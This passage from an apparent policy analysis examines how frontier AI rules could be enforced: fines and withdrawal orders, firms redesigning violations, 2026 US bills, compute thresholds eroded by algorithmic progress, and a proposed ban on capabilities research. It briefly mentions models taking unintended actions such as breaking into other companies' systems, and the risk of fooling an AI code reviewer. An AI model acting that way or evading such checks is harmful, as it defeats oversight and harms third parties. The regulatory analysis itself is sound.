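Serving customers costs money, so revenue overstates the gain. A prosecutor might also find several violations in one release, which would raise the fine. But even if only half of the extra revenue were profit and the prosecutor proved five violations, the expected Californian fine in this example would be less than the profit lost in four days of delay.

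The European fine is large enough to change a developer's decision, though it too is weaker when companies grow fast. The maximum depends on revenue in the previous financial year, so if a developer's sales have tripled since then, a fine of 3% of that revenue is 1% of this year's. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum for a first offence.

Because the FRONTIER Act's fine accrues daily, a company that has already broken the rule still saves money by stopping. If the chance of being fined is 50%, the fine would deter a single violation worth less than $500,000 a day to the company, or about $180 million a year. Almost any company would gain less than that by skipping a report, but keeping a profitable model on the market might be worth more.

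### When other losses matter more than the fine

An order to withdraw a model cuts off the gain from a violation, so it can work where the fine is too small. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model as well as fine its developer. If a fifth of the company's $50 billion in revenue came from Europe, losing that market for 55 days would cost it as much in sales as the maximum fine. The US government showed that it can act quickly against a known firm in June 2026, when it issued an order that made Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks.

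Such an order is credible only if the government is willing to accept the consequences. Once hospitals, banks and public agencies rely on a model, withdrawing it hurts them too, and the developer knows this. The threat is much stronger before release, when nobody depends on the model yet. The order cannot undo harm that has already happened during training or internal use.

Reputation deters a developer when its customers can learn of a violation, care about it and have another supplier to switch to. A bank choosing a model to handle its accounts would probably avoid a supplier that had lied about security. Customers have less reason to punish a company for risks that fall mostly on other people, such as the risk of a catastrophic accident.

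They may also never find out. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, and its co-signatories complained that neither the public nor lawmakers can see whether developers keep their own safety commitments. The signatories asked for mandatory independent audits and government-written standards. Even if fines stayed low, audits would make reputational damage a stronger sanction, because an adverse audit gives customers and journalists something specific to act on.

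### Redesigning the violation

Large companies can also respond to enforcement by changing their conduct just enough to escape the rule. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a repeated game. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, it can stop, or pay to modify the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again.

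When sanctions are capped, the game has three equilibria: the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

In a simplified version without interest, a violation earns m a month, the chance of detection in any month is q, the sanction is F and a redesign costs k. On average, the violation lasts 1/q months and earns m/q. If m/q is less than F, the firm complies because it expects to lose money even on the first attempt. If m/q is between F and F + k, the firm violates once and stops when caught. If m/q is greater than F + k, each new version is profitable on average, so the firm never stops.

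Take m as $10 million, F as $20 million and k as $30 million.

| Monthly chance of detection (q) | Average length of a violation | Earnings before detection | The firm's best choice | Cases for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | $200 million | Keep redesigning | 0.6 a year |
| 15% | 7 months | $67 million | Keep redesigning | 1.8 a year |
| 25% | 4 months | $40 million | Violate once, then stop | One in total |
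| 60% | 1.7 months | $17 million | Comply | None |

A regulator that raises q from 5% to 15% triples its caseload and its fines, which might make it look busy and successful. But it doesn't reduce the harm, because the firm is always violating in one form or another. The firm stops violating after the first case only if q is above 20%. In Jin and colleagues' full model, partial investment in monitoring can likewise produce congestion without deterrence.

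If AI tools halved the redesign cost k to $15 million, the regulator would need a 29% monthly chance of detection to stop the redesigning, and 25% would no longer be enough. AI also helps the regulator flag suspicious conduct, but staff have to review the flags. If they can review 100 a month and nine in ten are false alarms, they will confirm about ten violations a month, however many more flags the software produces. Jin and colleagues conclude that the false positive rate then matters as much as the intensity of detection.

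If the fine is capped at $1 million, as in California, no detection rate would make this firm comply from the start, because it earns more than that in a month. A detection rate above 32% would still stop it after the first case, but almost entirely because redesign is expensive.

The figures are invented, and the model assumes that the firm stops each version of the violation once the regulator recognises it. The model still shows why a small budget spread over many companies may achieve very little. With five to ten frontier developers, a government can afford to assign enough people to each to pass the minimum.

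### Regulating the firm in place of the model

A developer can legally avoid a compute threshold by building a model that falls just below it, and monitoring cannot prevent this. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024 together with its larger o1. These models reason at length before answering, so much of their ability comes from computation during use. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but it would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

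Counting the compute is also harder than it sounds. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include work repeated after a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and data that one model generates to train the next. They report industry estimates that post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text, takes 10 to 20% of the total compute. If a model takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a fifth of that is post-training, it exceeds California's threshold only if post-training counts. California does count it, but other states could settle these questions differently.

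One proposal is to regulate companies instead of individual models. A law would apply to any developer whose annual spending on AI research or computing power exceeds a set amount, whatever models it builds. It could then cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company protects its algorithmic secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff.

In the redesign model, this raises k. A developer can trim one training run to stay below a limit at modest cost, but a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI can get below a $1 billion limit only by cutting nine-tenths of its work. Spending also appears in accounts that auditors already check. The law would have to combine the spending of affiliated companies, as California does with revenue, to stop a developer from getting below the limit by dividing itself on paper.

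A spending trigger would miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model. A compute threshold would probably miss it too, since the cheaper method would need less compute. The possibility of such a company is therefore a weak reason to prefer compute thresholds, but a better reason to keep some rule about dangerous capabilities that applies to everybody. Legislators have begun to combine the approaches. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by compute, revenue and AI spending, and about five firms fall in the top tier.

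### The proposals of 2026

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

None of these bills would override stronger state laws, although a June draft, the Great American AI Act, contained a three-year bar on state rules about model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Keeping the states involved makes violations more likely to be detected. If federal and state officials each had an independent 30% chance of finding a violation, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of them found it.

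The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw the most advanced AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

| Proposal | Main enforcement tools | What an outsider can observe | What takes access or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
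| SAFE AI Act | Resident evaluators, blocking orders, liability | A public release | Internal use; whether human oversight is real |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | A release without approval | Internal use before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, daily fines | A missing report | Whether a safety framework is good enough |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Dissolution of companies, prison | Large new data centres | Whether a system counts as superintelligent |
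| Amodei's plan | Resident evaluators, power to block training, a waiting period | Large new data centres | Whether planned training is risky; use of a new model in research |

#### Resident evaluators and limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Testing before internal use matters because a developer may use its best model for months before selling it, and outsiders would not see a violation during that time. The sponsors also want civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

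The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities or the inputs to development grow. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. A resident evaluator can use computing records and accounts to check a limit on inputs. Checking a limit on capabilities requires a series of tests that both sides accept. The evaluators would have to run these tests themselves, since a developer close to its limit would have a reason to postpone them or play down the results.

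CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which is harder to check. An evaluator can confirm that a person approved each experiment, but it is much harder to tell whether that person reviewed it first.

The draft's other tool is to make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as breaking into another company's systems. Liability should work well for $50 million of damage, because the victim has a reason to investigate and the developer can pay. The damage from a catastrophe would exceed any developer's assets, so the draft has to rely on blocking orders for the largest risks. These orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

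#### Approval before release, and private verifiers

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Nobody can sell a model to the public in secret, so regulators would almost certainly detect an unapproved release, and even a moderate penalty would deter it. But the approval is only as useful as the checks behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, under a similar proposal, a pre-release check would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

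The workload looks manageable. If five developers each submit four models a year and one team needs six weeks per model, three teams are enough. Finding people who can do the work will be harder, because the developers want the same people and can pay them more.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would both rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the July version for this flexibility, because licensed verifiers would judge each developer's framework and Congress would not have to write technical details into law. An opinion article on the June draft, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), adds that the government could not run the tests itself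 because they don't exist yet. Under that draft, if a verifier found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

A verifier that depends on developers for income has a reason to be lenient, particularly when there are only about five large clients. Licensing verifiers helps if the regulator can revoke a licence and sometimes repeats the verifier's work. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are so few companies to cover. That seems right for existing tests, but private verifiers may be better at inventing new ones.

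#### Banning superintelligence

The Sanders and Casar bill would impose much heavier penalties, which Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* quotes as dissolution for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. For a developer worth $500 billion, even a 1% chance of dissolution is an expected loss of $5 billion. Its executives also live where American police can arrest them, unlike many of the people behind chip smuggling.

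The forbidden conduct is poorly defined. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The magazine Reason objected in an article titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Current models already outperform most people at many tasks in mathematics, coding and writing, so a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the definition covers products now on sale.

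Supporters could reply that legislatures often use broad words and leave agencies to define them. The bill would pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had written clear rules, and the regulator could publish a list of tests with pass marks, which would answer much of the objection for future systems. But people facing 20 years in prison need to know beforehand what the law forbids, and a company that fears dissolution will not report that it may have broken the law by accident.

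Timing is another problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A regulator can therefore apply a ban on a type of system only after the system at least partly exists. The temporary pause would be easier to enforce because the regulator could express it as a limit on compute.

#### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

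Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The wait is the part that most needs on-site inspectors, because using a model for research leaves records on the company's own computers but no sign visible to outsiders. Waiting is also expensive. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI will make many regulatory tasks cheaper, such as testing models and writing reports, but that automation cannot shorten a fixed delay. If the developer in the earlier example gained $1.4 million for each day it started sooner, skipping a 90-day wait would be worth about $120 million, so a fine on the scale of California's would not deter it.

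An official with the power to block training can see how much compute a planned run would use, but has to predict from earlier models whether the result would be dangerous. Officials will inevitably block some runs wrongly. A developer can appeal and try again, so such a mistake does much less harm than wrongly dissolving the company.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it against competitors. The worry is reasonable, because established developers can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over billions of dollars in revenue, while a start-up cannot. The usual reply is that rules like California's impose their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so small competitors escape most of the cost. Amodei's waiting period would also apply only to a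 company with a much stronger model than its competitors, which makes it a strange rule for a leading developer to choose if it wanted to hold others back.

Capture through people is harder to prevent. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though not that anyone's judgement was corrupted. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices every day may well hope to be hired there. A government could rotate them between companies, pay them competitively and impose a waiting period before they join a firm they have inspected. Even if these measures doubled the cost of the 200 evaluators to $96 million a year, the total would be less than a tenth of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

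## How fast algorithmic progress erodes a limit on compute

The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ are fixed, but the compute needed to build a model of a given ability keeps falling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes two ways this weakens a threshold. Developers in monitored data centres can build a dangerous model without exceeding the threshold, so governments have to lower it. Smaller, unmonitored clusters also become powerful enough to build one, and eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough. Barnett rates this erosion as almost impossible to reverse, unlike most failures of hardware monitoring. Recent estimates of how fast the required compute is falling differ enormously.

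### Measuring the fall in compute

Algorithmic progress is usually measured by r, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If one model reaches a certain test score after 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and another reaches the same score a year later with 10²⁴, then r is 10. This measure counts better training data as well as better algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) calls it software progress instead.

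Researchers estimate r in two ways. They can find the model that took the least compute to reach each level of capability and fit a line to the decline in compute over time, or fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date. Both methods require knowing how much compute each model took, which developers often keep secret, and tests that stay informative for years, which few do. Fitting a line to only a handful of models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 240 million a year.

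In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated r at about 3, using language models from 2012 to 2023. This became the standard figure, and Scher and colleagues used it in drafting their treaty. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of using open models. But the 2024 figure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports a critic's argument that correcting this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

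Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found a median of about 10× per year, with a range from 2× to 400×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025 and got either 16× or about 60×, depending on how it combined the results for different levels of capability. After considering other evidence, MIRI settled on 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Epoch AI's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

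MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers reproduce a capability that somebody has already reached. Latecomers can train their models on the output of the stronger model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and took 3% of the compute. A cap that stopped everyone from building a dangerous model would leave no model at that level to copy, so the catch-up figures probably overstate how fast such a cap would erode. The figures are more applicable if governments adopt the cap after somebody has built the model.

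Developers also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute, so a single rate of progress doesn't describe them all. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that companies may keep their best methods secret. A hidden project would benefit from those methods only if somebody published, leaked or rediscovered them.

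### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the measured progress may be a by-product of bigger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known improvements. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute, and together they saved only about a third as much as the product of their separate gains.

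By contrast, the Transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with the level of accuracy required. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this pattern to the training budgets of 2023 and get a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than the improvement in hardware.

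If this is right, a cap on compute also slows algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws this conclusion from an earlier version of the results. In that version, efficiency doubled about every 7 months (r = 3.3) while compute was growing, but would have doubled only about every 13 months (r = 1.9) at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the progress at constant compute comes from the Transformer, so without another invention of that size, progress under a cap would be even slower.

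The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the results for 2023 extrapolate by several orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out reasoning models and other advances in post-training. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and better data probably explains this more easily than scale does. A cautious government should probably plan for an r of around 10, even though progress may be slower, because it can raise a cap that turns out too strict but cannot take back a model that someone has already trained.

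### How long a cap lasts

Let N be the number of chips that a dangerous capability takes today, in a training run of fixed length. After t years it takes N divided by r to the power t. The run fits into a site that nobody can find once this number falls to D, the size of the smallest detectable facility, which happens after

t = ln(N/D) / ln(r)

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest cluster satellites can detect, D, is about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the capability requires 100,000 H100-equivalents today, regulators can rely on satellites to enforce the cap for 2.1 years if the required compute falls by a factor of r = 3 each year, or for 8.8 years if r = 1.3.

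Better hardware and longer training runs both shorten this time. If the capacity of a site with a given power supply grows by a factor h each year, D grows by h too. An evader who lets a run continue m times as long needs only N/m chips. The formula becomes

t = ln(N/(mD)) / (ln r + ln h)

The table uses h = 1.4, which matches the 32-fold gain in ten years that Gundlach and colleagues take from Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement. It uses m = 4, for a run that lasts a year instead of three months.

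| Yearly fall in compute (r) | Where the rate comes from | Years until the run can hide | With better chips | With a run four times as long | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Gains at very small scale | 8.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.1 | Reconstructed gains at 2023 scale | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Standard figure from 2024 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
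| 20 | MIRI's guess for catch-up | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Tracking new chips to keep them out of hidden sites therefore helps most when algorithmic progress is slow, and makes little difference at r = 10.

Governments have less control over how long an evader is willing to train a model, but training for longer only helps up to a point. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of r each year. An evader who wants the model as early as possible should never start a run that will take longer than 1/ln(r) years, because waiting for better algorithms and starting later would produce the model sooner. The limit is about 11 months if r = 3 and about five months if r = 10.

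The formula also assumes that r stays constant as the run shrinks. If new methods save more at large scale than at small scale, each further reduction is harder to achieve than the last, and a cap will erode more slowly in its later years than the table suggests.

Algorithmic progress makes a cap more expensive to enforce. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap in proportion to the compute that capability requires. In the earlier example, enforcing a cap by random visits cost $10 million a year at 10²⁶ FLOP and $7.5 billion at 10²⁴. Starting from 10²⁶, the annual cost would reach $7.5 billion after two years at r = 10, about four years at r = 3, and nearly 18 years at r = 1.3.

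Domestic thresholds have the same problem. If a legislature revises its threshold every two years, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 9 between revisions at r = 3, and by a factor of 100 at r = 10. An automatic yearly reduction would avoid the delay, but legislators would have to agree on a value for r. Developers would argue for a low value and could cite respectable research for it.

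### What it takes to invent a better method

A cap on compute could slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it if researchers needed a lot of compute to find better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and calculated the capacity of the hardware. The paper that introduced the Transformer used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

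Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many such innovations carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so developers can check that they work without training a whole model. They may still need a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, took almost no operations but required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

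Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. About half would have been possible with a limit of 8 H100s. The same was true of a limit on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is looser than the 8-chip limit. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in under two hours.

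The half of the innovations that the caps would have allowed may also account for much more than half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured to the Transformer alone, which would have fit easily under either cap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. These findings can both be true, because a method may need far more compute to prove at full scale than to invent, and Barnett counted only the first paper on each innovation.

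The computing power needed to develop algorithmic innovations is growing quickly. Excluding innovations that took negligible FLOP, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year (1.4 to 2.8). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at these levels might slow progress, although they are a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

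Published papers leave out much of the compute that research takes because they rarely include failed experiments. If a laboratory tries 20 ideas for each one that works, and each takes the same compute, an innovation listed at 10²⁰ FLOP took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. The dataset also excludes post-training, later tests at larger scale, and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which run a great many experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

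On the other hand, the figures show how much compute researchers used, and the researchers may have needed much less. People with plenty of compute have little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller tests, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That conclusion is convincing for the innovations in the dataset, which researchers developed when compute requirements were low, but less certain for innovations developed in 2028.

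### Substituting researchers for experiments

AI research needs people to think of ideas and compute to test them. When a cap makes compute scarce, a developer can hire more researchers to choose and design experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers, a developer will use about σ% less compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and people can largely replace the missing compute. They are complements if σ is below 1, so a shortage of compute holds back research even when the developer hires more people. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

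Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so a test at nearly full size took much more compute by the end of the period. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many such tests a company could run, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

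The difference greatly affects the value of a cap. In the next table, compute and researchers start out equally important, and the cap cuts research compute by 90% without changing the size of the model that researchers want to improve. Progress starts at r = 3 and slows in proportion to the research that remains. The last column applies the erosion formula to the fall from 100,000 to 10,000 chips.

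| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research that remains | Researchers needed to make up the loss | New r | Years until the run can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough | 1.1 | 21 |

Without the cut, developers could hide the run after 2.1 years. With the high estimate of σ, the cap therefore gains a little over two years, and developers can cancel that gain by hiring. With the low estimate, it gains 19 years, and hiring makes no difference. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long AI agreements can last, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, which matches the middle row.

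Neither estimate is reliable enough to base a treaty on. A σ of 2.58 cannot hold for very deep cuts, because the same formula implies that research would continue at about a third of its normal pace with no compute. The low estimate depends on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If that ratio changed over time, the low estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

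### Which compute the law restricts

The design of the cap may matter as much as σ. A cap on the size of each training run leaves a developer's other chips free for experiments. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete about 125 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of full-size tests is the research compute divided by the size of the largest run. If a law cuts the largest run tenfold without reducing the number of chips, the developer can run ten times as many full-size tests, so such a cap shifts effort towards algorithms. But developers cannot learn from those tests which methods would be useful above the cap, so discoveries like the Transformer might be harder to recognise.

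To deprive researchers of experiments, the law has to reduce research compute by more than it reduces the largest permitted run. Barnett suggests limiting the total operations each developer may use in a period, for example to 10²¹ FLOP a month, which a single H100 can perform at 40% utilisation. That budget is too small to also cover serving customers, so inspectors would have to separate research from customer use, and developers would have a strong incentive to disguise research as customer use. The draft treaty instead requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, but the 10,000 chips in the example could complete 12,500 runs of that size in a year without approval.

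AI itself may soon supply much of the research labour. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive, although Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. A 2.5-fold productivity gain would be enough to cancel a 90% cut in compute if σ is 2.58, but would hardly matter if σ is close to zero. AI systems doing research also run on chips, so under a limit on total compute, using them would leave less compute for experiments.

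AI assistance could also make r rise over time. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index on which successive versions of a leading model may differ by a single point. They calculate that if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%, progress would keep accelerating without any growth in compute. The recent gain is only about 9% per point, even using the fourfold figure, but they think it is increasing. If it passed 15%, algorithmic progress would speed up every year even under a perfectly enforced cap, and all the times in the erosion table would be too long.

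## A ban on AI capabilities research

A compute cap would stay effective for longer if nobody were looking for ways to train models with less computing power, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also ban much of that research. This ban would be unusually hard to enforce, because a researcher can have an idea without buying or building anything.

### What the draft would forbid

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training a model across many scattered sites. The restrictions also cover better AI chips and ways to manufacture them, partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays legal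 if it does not advance general abilities.

An international body would divide restricted research into controlled work, which governments would have to monitor, and prohibited work, which they would have to prevent. Governments also could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to do prohibited research on chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible.

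Scher and colleagues argue that models would keep improving under a compute cap as long as algorithms did. They expect algorithms to have plenty of room for improvement, because today's models need far more data than a person does to learn. At the standard estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two years. A cluster of that size is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

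Most of the detailed work on what to ban and how to verify the ban comes from MIRI, which favours a halt to AI development. Its estimates of what enforcement could achieve warrant some caution, although its researchers are frank about the weak points.

### Looking for violators

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator. The first is a government with a secret project, good security and perhaps hidden data centres. The second is an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that is known to inspectors and generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group, perhaps with ideological motives, who would make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

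The paper lists 28 ways to detect or prevent violations.

| Target | Number | Examples | Judged especially useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, signed statements from staff | Automated code review |
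| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what users ask models to do | Both of these |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Securing algorithms, data and models that could do AI research | None |

In an automated code review, an AI system reads all of a developer's code and reports to inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules, so the developer keeps its other secrets. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the review covered everything and that nobody had fooled the reviewing system.

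Checking large training runs for new methods makes a secret discovery less valuable. A covert group might invent a better method on a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to use the method at full scale, and inspectors there would see that nobody had declared it. In the rule g > pF, this check lowers the gain g and raises the detection probability p.

The check does not work if the group has its own large data centre. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem, because they can run both experiments and AI systems that do research. Small clusters add to the problem, because Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied needed less than the capacity of eight H100s, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. However, developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a small hidden laboratory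 often could not tell which of its ideas would work at a larger scale.

The researchers are easier to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Monitoring 30,000 researchers would cost $360 million a year if each inspector cost $240,000 a year and could keep track of 20 people. That is about a twentieth of the cost of enforcing the 10²⁴ cap through random visits to buildings. But the list of researchers would need constant updating, because tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI and some of them will become experts.

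Scher guesses that criminalising this research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. A reduction is plausible even when detection is poor, because most researchers want legal, paid work and investors would avoid a business they could not openly profit from.

Like the 90% cut in research compute considered earlier, a 90% cut in research effort could extend the two years in the example above to between 6.6 and 21 years, depending on how closely progress follows effort. Even a ban that some researchers evaded could therefore make a compute cap last much longer. But the researchers who gave up would mostly be those easiest to deter. Much of the remaining effort might come from secret government projects with plenty of money and chips, which could make faster progress than these figures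 suggest.

### What severe penalties do

When detection is unlikely, the sanction has to be severe. If a secret buyer would pay a researcher $5 million for a better training method, and the researcher has a 2% chance of being punished for selling it, deterrence requires a sanction as bad as losing $250 million. Few researchers have that much money, so most of the sanction would have to be prison. Scher and colleagues accept that penalties may need to be severe and suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

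The draft also calls for penalties proportionate to the violation, which marginal deterrence requires. If one forbidden experiment on eight chips brought 20 years in prison, a researcher who had already run it would have little reason to stop before building a dangerous model. But courts would struggle to grade offences by the importance of an idea, because its effects may not be clear for years. They could more easily consider the compute used, the number of people involved, or whether the defendant passed the method on.

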